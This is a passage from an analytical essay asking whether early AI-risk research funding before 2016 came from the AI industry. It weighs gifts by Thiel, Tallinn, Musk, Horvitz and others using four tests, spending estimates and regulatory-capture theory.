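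DeepMind would have found it much harder than Amlin to justify its funding to shareholders, because MIRI was warning people about the kind of machine DeepMind wanted to build. Amlin's case shows what ordinary corporate funding of an AI-risk institute looked like. It doesn't rule out a secret arrangement elsewhere, because a company that wanted to hide its role wouldn't choose a project as obviously useful to itself as Amlin's.

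Amazon Web Services and Infosys were also acting as companies when they backed OpenAI in December 2015. Infosys's chief executive, Vishal Sikka, wrote about its support on the company's blog. OpenAI mainly planned to build AI, so these commitments are weak evidence of who wanted people to worry about AI.

Later emails show what a company may want in return for its support. They became public only because Musk fell out with his co-founder Altman and sued OpenAI. In September 2016, Musk and Altman discussed cheap computing from Microsoft. The proposed terms would have had OpenAI promote one of Microsoft's AI tools, and Musk objected strongly. In the same exchange, Altman complained about Amazon's marketing demands.

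Of the individual donors, Eric Horvitz had the job closest to the subject of his gift. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, he led a panel in 2008 and 2009 on the long-term future of AI. The panel's interim report recorded general scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but recommended more research on making AI systems behave predictably. Five years later he and his wife endowed AI100 at Stanford, and he joined the committee that oversees it.

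Horvitz worked for Microsoft throughout. He thought the subject deserved study, but he told the BBC in January 2015 that he didn't expect people to lose control of AI. These views suited a large software company better than Yudkowsky's did, and Horvitz would have been a good choice if Microsoft had wanted someone to make the discussion calmer.

Horvitz worked at Microsoft, but he led the panel as president of a scientific society, and he and his wife paid for AI100. A researcher who has spent decades on AI may reasonably want to study its effects without his employer telling him to. The best evidence that Microsoft directed the work would be company records, such as ones showing that his managers had made it one of his objectives or repaid part of the gift. Without such evidence, his case only gives reason to investigate whether the company was involved, though there is more reason to do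 so than in the case of McCaleb, whose business was digital currency.

### Who decided what the money paid for

The terms of a gift can also serve a company's interests. A donor who restricts the money to one project, sits on the recipient's board or picks the researchers has more opportunity to make the work useful to a company. With a general gift, the recipient decides how to spend it, although a charity with few large donors may still try to please them.

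FLI's 2015 grant competition is the best publicly documented. Musk announced his gift after FLI's conference in Puerto Rico that January. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, FLI planned to distribute $6 million of the money in this first competition, for individual projects and new research centres. FLI published the call for proposals with a longer document on research priorities.

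The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported in March that about 300 teams had requested a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals by 17 May. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015), by an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, then named the 37 teams that passed the review. On these figures, about one applicant in eight succeeded, as did about half of those who reached the second round.

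This process makes it difficult for a donor to steer money to a favoured researcher. Musk would have had to influence the reviewers or get FLI to overrule them. Daniel Dewey, who was heavily involved in running the competition, later went to work for Open Philanthropy, the programme's other funder. That link is relevant, but it didn't involve an AI company.

The reviewers could only choose among proposals responding to FLI's call for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER (2015) reported that most of Musk's money would go to technical work, with the rest for fields such as economics, law and policy. A company could welcome nearly all of this. A call for research on how governments could stop companies from building advanced AI would have been much less welcome. So if the competition served the industry, it probably did so through its subject, which Musk and FLI chose before the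 reviewers read any proposals.

Musk had no formal power to direct the recipients' work after the gift. He was an adviser to CSER and FLI, and advisers don't normally vote on spending. Tallinn had more influence as a founder of both, but he had left DeepMind's board more than a year before the competition.

The gifts to MIRI are harder to assess. A donor was unlikely to buy a particular result by joining a matching drive, as Tallinn did, but Thiel may have given on quite different terms. The Thiel Foundation's tax returns should state the purpose of each grant, which could show whether the money paid for the Singularity Summit, a named project or MIRI's general costs.

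Donors had the most control at OpenAI, where Musk and Altman gave money, co-founded the organization and co-chaired its board. The people who gave the money were largely the ones who decided how to spend it.

### What large companies wanted at the time

The evidence from before 2016 is patchy, but most of it suggests that large technology companies did not like what the recipients of the early gifts were saying. If the companies had been behind the gifts, they would probably have liked it.

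The most direct account comes from *Genius Makers*, a history of the field by the journalist Cade Metz, which Lovely summarises. Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to their first meeting, in 2014, to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought several Facebook researchers to help, including Yann LeCun. According to Metz, Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook could do harm with their sudden push into AI.

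This is one journalist's reconstruction of a private meeting, but it still counts against the claim that the industry was promoting fear of AI. The head of one of the largest companies in the field apparently expected that fear to bring regulation he didn't want. The meeting also involved Musk, who became the largest AI-risk donor of the period a few months later. If his gift to FLI was part of an industry plan, Facebook was not involved in that plan.

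Public statements from other companies were similarly dismissive. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who warned of an AI apocalypse. Bill Gates did say in January 2015 that he couldn't understand why some people weren't concerned about AI, but he had stepped down as Microsoft's chairman the year before.

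Lovely also reports that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, took the possibility of extinction seriously in private but dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". When Google bought DeepMind, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board because the smaller company's founders insisted on one.

Companies were friendlier to the milder version of the message. LeCun, Horvitz, Google's Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind signed the open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI that FLI published in January 2015. The letter called for research and didn't ask anyone to stop building AI. A company therefore seems more likely to have supported FLI's grants than to have supported Yudkowsky. But signing a letter doesn't show a willingness to fund the research, and researchers can sign without speaking for their employers.

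In June 2015, when Altman was running Y Combinator and was about to help found OpenAI, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies", as Lovely quotes him. The remark shows that someone in the industry could talk about extinction without thinking it bad for business. But it is hard to infer a company plan from it, particularly one that could explain gifts made several years earlier.

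### Owners who need no instruction

One objection to the mandate test is that a controlling owner can help his company without any instruction. This objection is strongest for Musk, who ran Tesla. He could have funded FLI's grants to make driver assistance more reliable without any record in Tesla's minutes, so the absence of a mandate is weak evidence that he didn't have Tesla in mind. The way FLI awarded the grants is better evidence, since an owner with a technical problem to solve would normally do better to hire engineers than to let independent reviewers pick 37 projects on subjects that included law and economics.

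The objection is much weaker for Tallinn. He had about 1% of the shares and one vote on a board of five or six, so he couldn't decide on his own what was in DeepMind's interests. Thiel falls between the two. His fund was DeepMind's largest shareholder by the time of the sale, so he had more reason to help the company without being asked, but most of the fund's money probably belonged to other people.

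A critic who explains the missing instructions this way also has to drop the claim that AI companies organised the early funding, and argue instead that a few rich men each saw the same advantage for themselves.

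## Classifying seven gifts and recounting the totals

The four tests give different verdicts on most of the best-known gifts, partly because they measure different things and partly because some facts are missing. In the table, "clear" means the known records settle the verdict. "Arguable" means they favour it, but a missing fact or another reading of the test could reverse it. "Unknown" means they don't favour either answer. "Industry" means the AI industry unless the entry names another one.

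| Gift | Payer test: did a company pay? | Mandate test: did the donor give on a company's behalf? | Stake test: did the donor have enough at stake? | Network test: was the donor in the circle that owns and runs the industry? | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel to MIRI, winter 2005–06 | No, clear: Thiel put up the money | No, clear: he worked for no AI company | No, clear: DeepMind did not exist | Yes, arguable: he invested in technology, but there was hardly an AI industry to belong to | None; the last verdict depends on what counts as the industry in 2006 |
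| Thiel Foundation to MIRI, 2011 to January 2014 | No, clear: the foundation paid | No, arguable: nobody has found an instruction | Yes, arguable: a small rise in DeepMind's value would usually have repaid him | Yes, clear: he co-founded DeepMind's largest investor | Thiel's share of Founders Fund's gains; the fund's letters to its investors |
| Tallinn to MIRI and CSER, December 2011 to January 2014 | No, clear: he gave in his own name | No, arguable: he also gave before and after he was a director | Unknown: the one gift with a known size is just under the limit | Yes, clear: he was a DeepMind investor and director | The total he gave in those two years; DeepMind's board minutes |
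| Amlin to FHI | Insurance: yes, clear. AI: no, clear | Insurance: yes, clear. AI: no, arguable | No, clear: it was an insurer | Any AI shares among Amlin's investments |
| Eric and Mary Horvitz to Stanford (AI100), December 2014 | No, clear: the couple paid | Unknown: he worked on AI at Microsoft | Unknown: neither the gift nor his holdings are public | Yes, arguable: he was a senior researcher, not a founder or a known investor | The size of the gift; his Microsoft shares; his objectives at work |
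| Musk to FLI, January 2015 | No, clear: Musk paid | No, arguable: independent reviewers chose the projects | Unknown: it depends on how far Tesla was an AI company | Yes, clear: he ran Tesla and had invested in two AI start-ups | The part of Tesla's value that came from driver assistance; the gift agreement |
| Nine backers to OpenAI, December 2015 (pledge) | Partly, clear: two of the nine were companies | Companies: yes, clear. Others: unknown | Companies: yes, arguable. Others: unknown | Yes, clear: most were technology founders, investors or companies | What each backer promised, paid and owned |

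### Where the tests disagree

Thiel's gift in 2005–06 could count as industry money only under the network test, and only if everyone in technology is treated as part of an industry that DeepMind, Google and Facebook had yet to build. Thiel's network is easier to document by 2015. SMU's biography of Thiel lists SpaceX and LinkedIn among the companies he had backed, and the founders of both, Musk and Hoffman, joined him in pledging money to OpenAI.

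The payer test and the stake test give different results for the Thiel Foundation's later gifts. The foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), its tax return for 2014, lists $250,000 for MIRI among the grants paid that year and reports no relationship between MIRI and the foundation's managers. But Thiel had probably promised the money earlier. He offered to match gifts to MIRI's winter fundraiser until 15 January 2014, up to $250,000, and the drive reached that limit. Eleven days after the deadline, Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind. If this was the same $250,000, Thiel made the commitment while Founders Fund still owned its DeepMind shares, and the foundation may have paid after the fund had sold them.

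The date of the promise suits the stake test better, because that is when Thiel decided to give. DeepMind was worth roughly $110 million in 2013, judging by what investors paid for new shares. A 0.8% rise in that value would have added $250,000 to Founders Fund's stake. Thiel himself stays within the 10% limit if he was entitled to more than about a twelfth of the fund's gains, which is likely for a co-founder but not documented.

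The terms of the match are some evidence against a mandate. Thiel offered $3 for every dollar from people who had given MIRI less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. Someone who wanted leverage over MIRI would have had little reason to pay extra for new large donors, who would make MIRI less dependent on him. The "General Grant" label on the foundation's return probably identifies only the programme the money came from, not whether the payment had conditions, since the foundation used the same label for a $350,000 payment to a film company.

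Tallinn's result under the stake test depends on how much he gave to AI-risk work while he held the shares. Nobody has published that total, since MIRI lists only his lifetime giving. At the 2013 value of his stake, $1.1 million, he counts as exposed only if those gifts came to $110,000 or less. The $100,000 he gave MIRI in 2013–14 is within that limit, but another $10,000 for CSER would bring him to it. At a sale price of $600 million, the limit would be $600,000.

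Oddly, this means that the more Tallinn gave, the less his money looks like industry money. That makes sense if the worry is profit, because a large gift is harder to earn back from a small holding. But if the worry is influence, a larger gift should look more like industry money, because a recipient has more reason to please a donor who gives more.

Amlin is a difficult case for the payer test because a critic could truthfully write that FHI took industry money, and most readers would wrongly take that to mean the AI industry. MIRI's $89,000 in kind from Investling raises the same problem. Anyone making a claim based on who paid therefore has to specify the industry.

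Only the payer test gives a firm "no" for AI100. The other three tests depend on facts about Horvitz's job and savings that he and Microsoft have had no reason to publish, so the gift is poor evidence for either side. Musk's main holdings are public, so whether his gift to FLI counts as industry money depends on whether Tesla belonged to the AI industry, which more documents about Musk would not settle.

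The OpenAI pledge doesn't fit a single category. Two of its nine backers were companies, but the individual amounts are unknown, so the companies' share is too. By OpenAI's later figures, Musk supplied roughly a third of the money that arrived, so the companies supplied at most about two-thirds, and possibly very little.

### Recounting 2014 and 2015

The only totals for the field are Farquhar's estimates of spending on AI Impacts, $1.75 million for 2014 and $3.28 million for 2015. He sorted them by employer. If an employer counts as the payer of its own staff, industry's share is easy to work out:

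- 2014: $0 of $1.75 million, or 0%
- 2015: $0.70 million of $3.28 million, or 21%
- 2015, with OpenAI treated as a nonprofit: $0.55 million of $3.28 million, or 17%

The 2015 share is uncertain because it is based on about two and a third researcher-years at a guessed $300,000 each. At $200,000 each the share would be 15%, and at $500,000 it would be 31%. Farquhar also warned that a researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work. The companies' share of spending therefore probably overstates their researchers' share of the work.

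Counting by stake is harder, because it requires knowing where MIRI's and FHI's money came from. The records allow only the lower and upper bounds given below. The lower bound includes gifts from donors with a documented holding in DeepMind or Vicarious, whatever its size, since the amounts invested in Vicarious are not public. The upper bound includes everything spent by any organisation that such a donor supported. By convention, both treat a gift as spent in the year the recipient got it. But MIRI's 2014 tax return, republished by the website Civic Intelligence, shows about $290,000 more in contributions than in expenses, so MIRI could in principle have left all of Thiel's $250,000 unspent that year.

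For 2014, the lower bound is that $250,000, or 14% of $1.75 million. It excludes the $104,822 McCaleb gave MIRI that year, because he has no documented AI holdings. It also excludes Tallinn, whose company had invested in Vicarious, because nobody has published how much of the $200,000 summer match he paid. If he paid all of it, the share would be 26%.

The upper bound for 2014 is all of MIRI's $0.95 million, or 54% of the field's spending. FHI spent the rest, and no public record shows a gift to it that year from a donor with AI shares. Evidence of such a gift, even for $1,000, would raise the upper bound to 100%. This is a serious weakness of the method, which assigns an organisation's whole budget to a donor who may have paid for very little of it.

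By 2015 the donors had changed. *2015 in review* (Malo 2016), MIRI's account of that year, reports that Thiel stopped giving and that FLI gave MIRI $166,943. FLI's research money came from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Both had links to Vicarious, so the lower bound includes FLI's grants regardless of which donor's money funded each one. Through FLI, the same two donors also funded the new AI strategy centre at FHI, which spent about $0.13 million in 2015. Together these sums make $0.30 million, or 9% of $3.28 million.

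Malo reports a single gift of $219,000 from an anonymous donor in 2015. If that donor owned shares in Vicarious, the lower bound would rise sharply, to 16%. Under the stricter 10% limit, Musk's Vicarious shares would almost certainly not count, so most of FLI's money would be excluded from the industry total unless Tesla counts as an AI company.

The upper bound counts all of MIRI's and FHI's spending, including the strategy centre's, because both had received money from FLI. That is $2.58 million, or 79%. The three AI developers spent the remaining 21% on their own researchers. Those salaries aren't gifts, but it would be strange to leave them out of a count by stake, since a company has a greater interest in its own fortunes than any outside investor does. Adding them raises the lower bound to 30% and the upper bound to 100%.

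| Way of counting | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| By payer, with employers as payers | 0% | 21% |
| By payer, with OpenAI as a nonprofit | 0% | 17% |
| By stake, gifts only | 14% to 54% | 9% to 79% |
| By stake, with companies' own spending | 14% to 54% | 30% to 100% |

The ranges are too wide to show whether exposed donors paid for most of the field or hardly any of it. A list of gifts to MIRI and FHI for these two years, with names, dates and amounts, would narrow the ranges more than any better estimate of what the donors' shares were worth. MIRI must have a list of the gifts it received, and the University of Oxford should have one for FHI.

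### Stating the test, the year and the denominator

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the choice of test. Thiel's $250,000 equalled 14% of Farquhar's estimate of the field's spending in 2014, 20% of the contributions MIRI reported that year, and 3% of the grants the Thiel Foundation paid. MIRI's tax return lists only $418,511 of its expenses under research and outreach programmes, and the rest under management and fundraising. Leaving out that overhead could raise Thiel's share of the field from 14% to 21%. In 2014 MIRI also switched from recording money when it arrived to recording it when it was due, so part of the match may belong in its 2013 income.

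Counting awards instead of spending changes the 2015 shares even more. FLI awarded about $7 million that July, and *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, a survey of the field's finances, puts the strategy centre's part at $1.5 million. By Farquhar's figures, the centre spent less than a tenth of that by the end of the year. Adding the $7 million to MIRI's other contributions ($1.42 million), FHI's existing budget ($0.80 million) and the companies' own spending ($0.70 million) gives a total of $9.9 million. Musk and Open Philanthropy then account for about 71% of the field's money in 2015, instead of 9%, and the companies' share falls from 21% to 7%. This total is rough because it mixes awards, contributions and spending, but someone could use it without misstating any fact.

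A claim that the early field was or was not industry-funded should therefore name its test, its year and its denominator. Readers can check and dispute claims such as "AI developers' own researchers accounted for about a fifth of estimated spending on AI risk in 2015" or "Farquhar's estimate includes no spending by AI companies in 2014". "Tech billionaires funded AI safety" could mean a share of 9% or 71% in the same year, and "the field was independent of industry" is just as vague. Timelines Wiki reasonably calls Thiel and Tallinn key funders of the early ecosystem, but a reader could take that to mean a tenth of the money or nearly all of it.

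Without a total for the whole field before 2014, a percentage for 2010 or 2012 can only describe one organisation, in practice MIRI. Anyone who quotes such a percentage should say that it covers only one organisation.

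## What each reading predicts

None of the four tests shows why a donor gave or whether the gift changed anything. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about the similar problem of how outsiders can tell whether an industry brought about a rule that benefits it.

### Proving capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices. An AI company might want a licence that new labs can't afford, or restrictions on free models that compete with its own. Stigler thought industries usually prefer such limits to cash, because cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it.

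Much of Stigler's evidence consists of rules that matched an industry's interests. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks. Stigler found stricter limits where railways carried goods over short distances, because trucks competed best with them there. Texas and Louisiana allowed 7,000 pounds of cargo on a truck that served two or more railway stations, but 14,000 pounds on a truck that served only one and so took no business from the railway.

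Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to a principle Stigler stated a few years later, that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Almost any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss say that someone who claims an industry has captured a regulation should do three things:

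- say what the public interest was, in a form that other people could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended this, and that its actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change

Motive alone doesn't meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police have a reason to investigate the son, but not enough to convict him. Carpenter and Moss accept that insisting on proof of intent will miss some real cases, but think false diagnoses are now the more common mistake. Even their best American example falls short of the standard. According to Stigler, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938, yet Carpenter and Moss say proof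 that the airlines' own actions caused this is still elusive.

The public interest is also hard to establish. Engstrom (2013) points out that every claim of capture depends on a difficult comparison with what policy would have been without it. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring policy against the laws a legislature has passed, so that capture means moving policy away from the purposes of those laws. This doesn't help with gifts made before a legislature had passed any law on the subject.

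For AI, whether a gift contributed to capture also depends on whether the danger is real, though whether it was industry money does not. If advanced AI could kill everyone, strict rules on it serve the public even if they also make one company rich, but if it couldn't, the same rules may be a serious mistake.

### Sincere campaigners and people who profit

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* is the best-known account of how conviction and profit can lead people to support the same law. He published it in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Baptists want the law to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same law because it removes their competition for a day. Both groups gain without having to deceive or even speak to each other.

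The two groups disagree about the details. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle notes that Baptists might also support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition and just as much drinking. He suggests looking for clauses that reveal the profiteers, such as exemptions for existing businesses or a requirement to use one particular technology. In 1977, for example, the US Clean Air Act required new coal-fired power plants to install costly scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal welcomed the requirement, as did most environmental groups.

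Yandle also describes the campaign to protect the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. Logging restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest, but only 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser. Timber prices soared, and the company's profit for one quarter was 81% higher than a year earlier. We can't infer from that profit whether conservationists cared about owls. Weyerhaeuser also employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own, which is better evidence of the company's intentions than its profit is.

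People seeking profit sometimes fund sincere campaigners. *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* uses compulsory disclosure reports to document coalitions in Arkansas counties that were voting on whether to legalize alcohol. Many of these coalitions joined churches with liquor stores from neighbouring counties where alcohol was already legal, and most of the money came from the stores. In *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, Shogren (1990) uses a formal model to show that people seeking profit do best to subsidize sincere campaigners, except under certain conditions. The campaign then hides their purpose, which makes it extremely difficult to measure how much of the lobbying is about profit.

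Shogren's model is the closest to what critics suspect about the early AI-risk money. The model assumes that the recipients are sincere, so proof that Yudkowsky believed everything he wrote would not refute it. The donor may be sincere too, since one person can fear AI and own shares in a company that benefits from that fear.

The industry reading and the personal reading can both be partly true. They lead to different predictions only if each includes a claim about what the donor would have done without the shares. On a stricter version of the industry reading, the donor would have given much less or nothing, because the prospect of gain affected the decision. On the matching version of the personal reading, the donor would have given about as much.

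### From a gift to a gain

For a gift to have paid off through regulation, four things would have had to happen in turn:

1. **The gift changed research.** The recipient did work that it would not otherwise have done, or dropped work that it would have done. This was possible from the start, since one large donor could pay for a good part of MIRI's budget.
2. **The research changed public debate.** Journalists, executives or officials took up the recipient's ideas. This was also possible, mainly towards the end of the period, after Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014.
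3. **The debate changed the law.** There was little opportunity for this before 2016, because few laws dealt specifically with AI. Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars in 2011, but it had nothing to do with extinction.
4. **The law helped the donor's company.** Without a law on AI risk, no company could gain from one.

Someone who says that the early gifts produced regulatory capture before 2016 therefore can't name a regulation that was captured. They could make the claim about later years, but the donor would have to hold shares that benefited from the law when it arrived. DeepMind's investors sold their shares in January 2014, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act in March 2023. In 2012 the investors couldn't have known when they would sell, but venture capital funds normally aim to sell within about ten years.

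The gifts could also have changed how officials thought long before any law was proposed. Carpenter and Moss discuss this as "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary without noticing. They apply the same standard to it as to other forms of capture, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harmed the public and came from firms' deliberate efforts to benefit themselves. A private donor's gift in 2012 meets that standard only if it was part of a firm's effort, so this claim also depends on the missing evidence of a corporate mandate.

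A claim about motive requires only that the donor expected the chain to work, while a claim about effect requires that it did work. But a sensible donor would also have allowed for the chance of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had. The whole chain would then succeed one time in 16. A 0.8% rise in DeepMind's 2013 value would have repaid Thiel's $250,000 if all of Founders Fund's stake had been his. With a one-in-16 chance of success, the rise would have had to be about 13% for the donation to break even on average.

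The claim becomes easier to believe if the company gained something other than a favourable law, because fewer steps separate the gift from the benefit:

- **Hype.** Investors pay more for the company's shares because of the warnings. The evidence would be investors who cited the warnings, or a higher price than the company's work could explain.
- **Talent.** The gift supports a community of able people, and the company hires from it. The public need never hear about the research. The evidence would be recruits who came from the funded groups and would not have joined otherwise.
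- **Access.** The donor meets researchers and other investors early, or gets a hearing from officials later. The evidence would be introductions or invitations that led to a deal or a decision.

All three could have happened before 2016. They are also less serious accusations, because attracting investors and recruits is ordinary business and need not harm the public. A critic should still have to show that the donor intended the benefit and that the gift helped produce it, even though Carpenter and Moss did not write their standard for accusations like these.

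The evidence for hype is weak even in recent years, when far more people have heard the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also spreading. It finds no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and says ChatGPT probably explains both. Risto Uuk has an interest in the answer because he works for FLI, which took some of the early money.

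Their argument applies less well to DeepMind, which was raising a few million pounds in 2011 and needed to excite only a few investors, not the public. Some of those investors may have read Yudkowsky. To show that hype helped DeepMind, a critic would need evidence that investors paid more, or invested at all, because of donor-funded work.

### Observations that would separate the readings

The table uses the stricter version of each reading, so "industry" here means that the prospect of gain affected the gift.

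| What to look at | More likely if the industry reading is right | More likely if the personal reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's giving over time | It rises after the donor buys AI shares and falls after the donor sells them | It follows the donor's wealth and worries, whatever happens to the shares |
| What funded researchers say about the donor's company | They leave it out, or criticise only its rivals | They criticise it as readily as any other company |
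| The rules that the donor supports | They cost rivals more than they cost the donor's company | Some of them would cost the donor money |
| The donor's private letters | They discuss benefits to a company, or show little concern about the danger | They give the same reasons as the donor's public statements |
| Similar donors without AI shares | They give little or nothing | They give about as much |

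A rise in giving after a donor buys AI shares is weaker evidence of a financial motive than it looks, because someone who becomes convinced that AI will transform the world may buy shares in an AI company and give to AI-risk research for the same reason. A sale is more informative because it removes the financial interest and leaves the donor with cash. A donor who gave to protect the shares should then stop or cut back, while a donor worried about AI risk can afford to give more.

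Researchers may have kept silent about the donor's company only because they feared losing the money. That would be evidence of influence, but the donor need not have wanted it. Silence is also evidence only if the company was prominent enough to criticise. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepMind before Google bought it, so its absence from a paper written in 2012 is very weak evidence of influence.

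A donor risks little by supporting costly rules when nobody is about to pass any. That support counts for more if the donor pays for a campaign or backs a specific bill that would bind the donor's own company. Any exemptions in the bill also matter, for the reason Yandle gives.

People can read too much into private letters. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss answer that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. A similar letter from an early AI-risk donor would be strong evidence of motive, but it wouldn't show that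 the plan had worked.

Comparing donors with and without AI shares is only useful if they are otherwise alike. We can't infer from a retired programmer's $500 gift what someone worth $1 billion would have given without a stake in DeepMind. Also, if several people in one circle of founders gave at the same time, those without AI shares may have been following the example of friends who had them.

### How much an observation should count

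Few of these observations would be impossible on either reading, so they can only make one of them more or less likely. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the industry reading is true ÷ probability of the observation if the personal reading is true

A ratio above 1 supports the industry reading, a ratio below 1 supports the personal reading, and a ratio of 1 favors neither. Multiplying the prior odds on the industry reading by the ratio gives the updated odds.

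Suppose a donor sells every AI share and gives just as much to AI-risk research the next year as before. The numbers here are illustrative. If the donor had been giving for the sake of the shares, there might be a 30% chance of this, since people also give out of habit or to keep up a reputation. If the donor had been giving from conviction, the chance might be 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third.

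Someone who thought the two readings equally likely started with odds of 1 to 1, and should now have odds of 1 to 3. That is a 25% chance that the industry reading is true. People who started elsewhere end up elsewhere:

| Starting view | Chance of the industry reading before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 80% | 57% |
| Undecided | 50% | 25% |
| Defender | 20% | 8% |

The critic still thinks, reasonably, that the industry reading is more likely than not. One observation of this strength can't settle the dispute, but a few independent ones could. A second year of giving after the sale would count for less than the first, because a donor who continued for one year would probably continue for another on either reading. Multiplying by one third twice would therefore exaggerate the evidence. It is best to fix the probabilities, like the threshold for the stake test, before looking at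 the records.

The ratio also shows why a donor's stated motive is such weak evidence. Nearly every donor who fears extinction will say so, and nearly every donor who hopes to profit will say the same, because saying it is easy and admitting the real reason would spoil the plan. If the chances of saying it are 98% for the sincere donor and 95% for the other, the ratio is 0.97, and someone who was undecided should lower their probability that the donor hopes to profit from 50% to 49%.

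A statement is stronger evidence if the speaker would have lost something, or gained nothing, by making it insincerely. A donor who expressed the same fear in a private letter years before buying any AI shares had less reason to pretend. An admission that the gift was meant to help a company would be stronger still, because hardly anyone who gave from conviction would make one.

### Why don't more technology chiefs warn of extinction?

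To test whether warning about AI is profitable, Lovely looks at who gives the warnings. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had benefited greatly from the AI boom. If talk of extinction served their interests, he argues, their leaders should have been among its keenest promoters. Musk was the only serving head of these companies who had explicitly said that AI could end humanity.

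Most of the others played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. In 2018, Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of general AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but avoided a question about extinction.

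The pattern has a few exceptions. Sundar Pichai of Google named loss of control as a possible downside in April 2023. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed that year's statement on extinction, although Nadella wasn't worried. Still, the pattern would be surprising if warnings of extinction helped the whole industry, so it is strong evidence against that version of the charge.

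A commenter on Lovely's article replied that companies have different market strategies, so the warnings may be profitable for some and not others. The commenter quoted a paper on open-source AI that describes two businesses closely tied to Microsoft lobbying in apparently opposite directions. GitHub, which depends on open-source programmers, wanted exceptions for open-source AI, while OpenAI argued that the most powerful models should not be open, and Microsoft could gain from both positions.

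Capture theory supports the reader's reply. Carpenter and Moss note that companies can easily unite behind less regulation, since it may lower costs for all of them. Barriers to new competitors divide them, because some firms gain and others lose. If rules to prevent extinction would help only a few AI companies, most technology chiefs would dismiss the danger, which is what Lovely found. His evidence therefore does little to distinguish the narrower charge from the personal reading.

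But critics who make the narrower charge have to say in advance which companies gain. Otherwise they can treat a company's warnings as hype and its reassurances as strategy, and nothing the company says could count against the theory. The Microsoft example shows this problem, because a company with allies on both sides fits almost any account of its interests.

One candidate is the largest companies, which can best afford to comply with complicated rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug-safety rules favour large, established firms over small innovators, and the bank rules of 2010 led many small banks to close, though both sets of rules may do good overall. If this theory is right, Google and Meta should have welcomed strict AI rules. But Lovely reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed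 Senate Bill 1047, a Californian bill he calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States.

Young labs that need money and staff may also benefit from warnings about AI risk. Lovely says Altman and Amodei both became more optimistic in public as their companies grew, as one would expect if warnings had been useful mainly at the start. Lovely attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but accepts that their views may really have changed. All of these explanations predict the same change in tone, so the change can't show which is right.

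The choice of candidate matters a great deal for gifts made before 2014. DeepMind was then a small company looking for investors and researchers, so its owners could plausibly have gained from hype or talent. Expensive safety rules would probably have hurt it more than they hurt Google. Small firms sometimes get special treatment. Stigler found that the smallest American oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, against 3.8% for the largest. A DeepMind investor who funded AI-risk research in the hope of regulation would have had to count on similar treatment in a law nobody had yet drafted.

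## How the predictions compare with what the donors said and did

Access is the only gain that a donor clearly received from AI-risk work before 2016. Thiel became DeepMind's first large investor through a conference that he had helped MIRI start.

### Thiel

According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, Thiel, MIRI and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded the conference in 2006. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they set up DeepMind. The philosopher Émile Torres writes in Salon that Hassabis followed Thiel home afterwards, asked him for money and got $1.85 million. Hagey's 2025 account, *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect DeepMind with Thiel.

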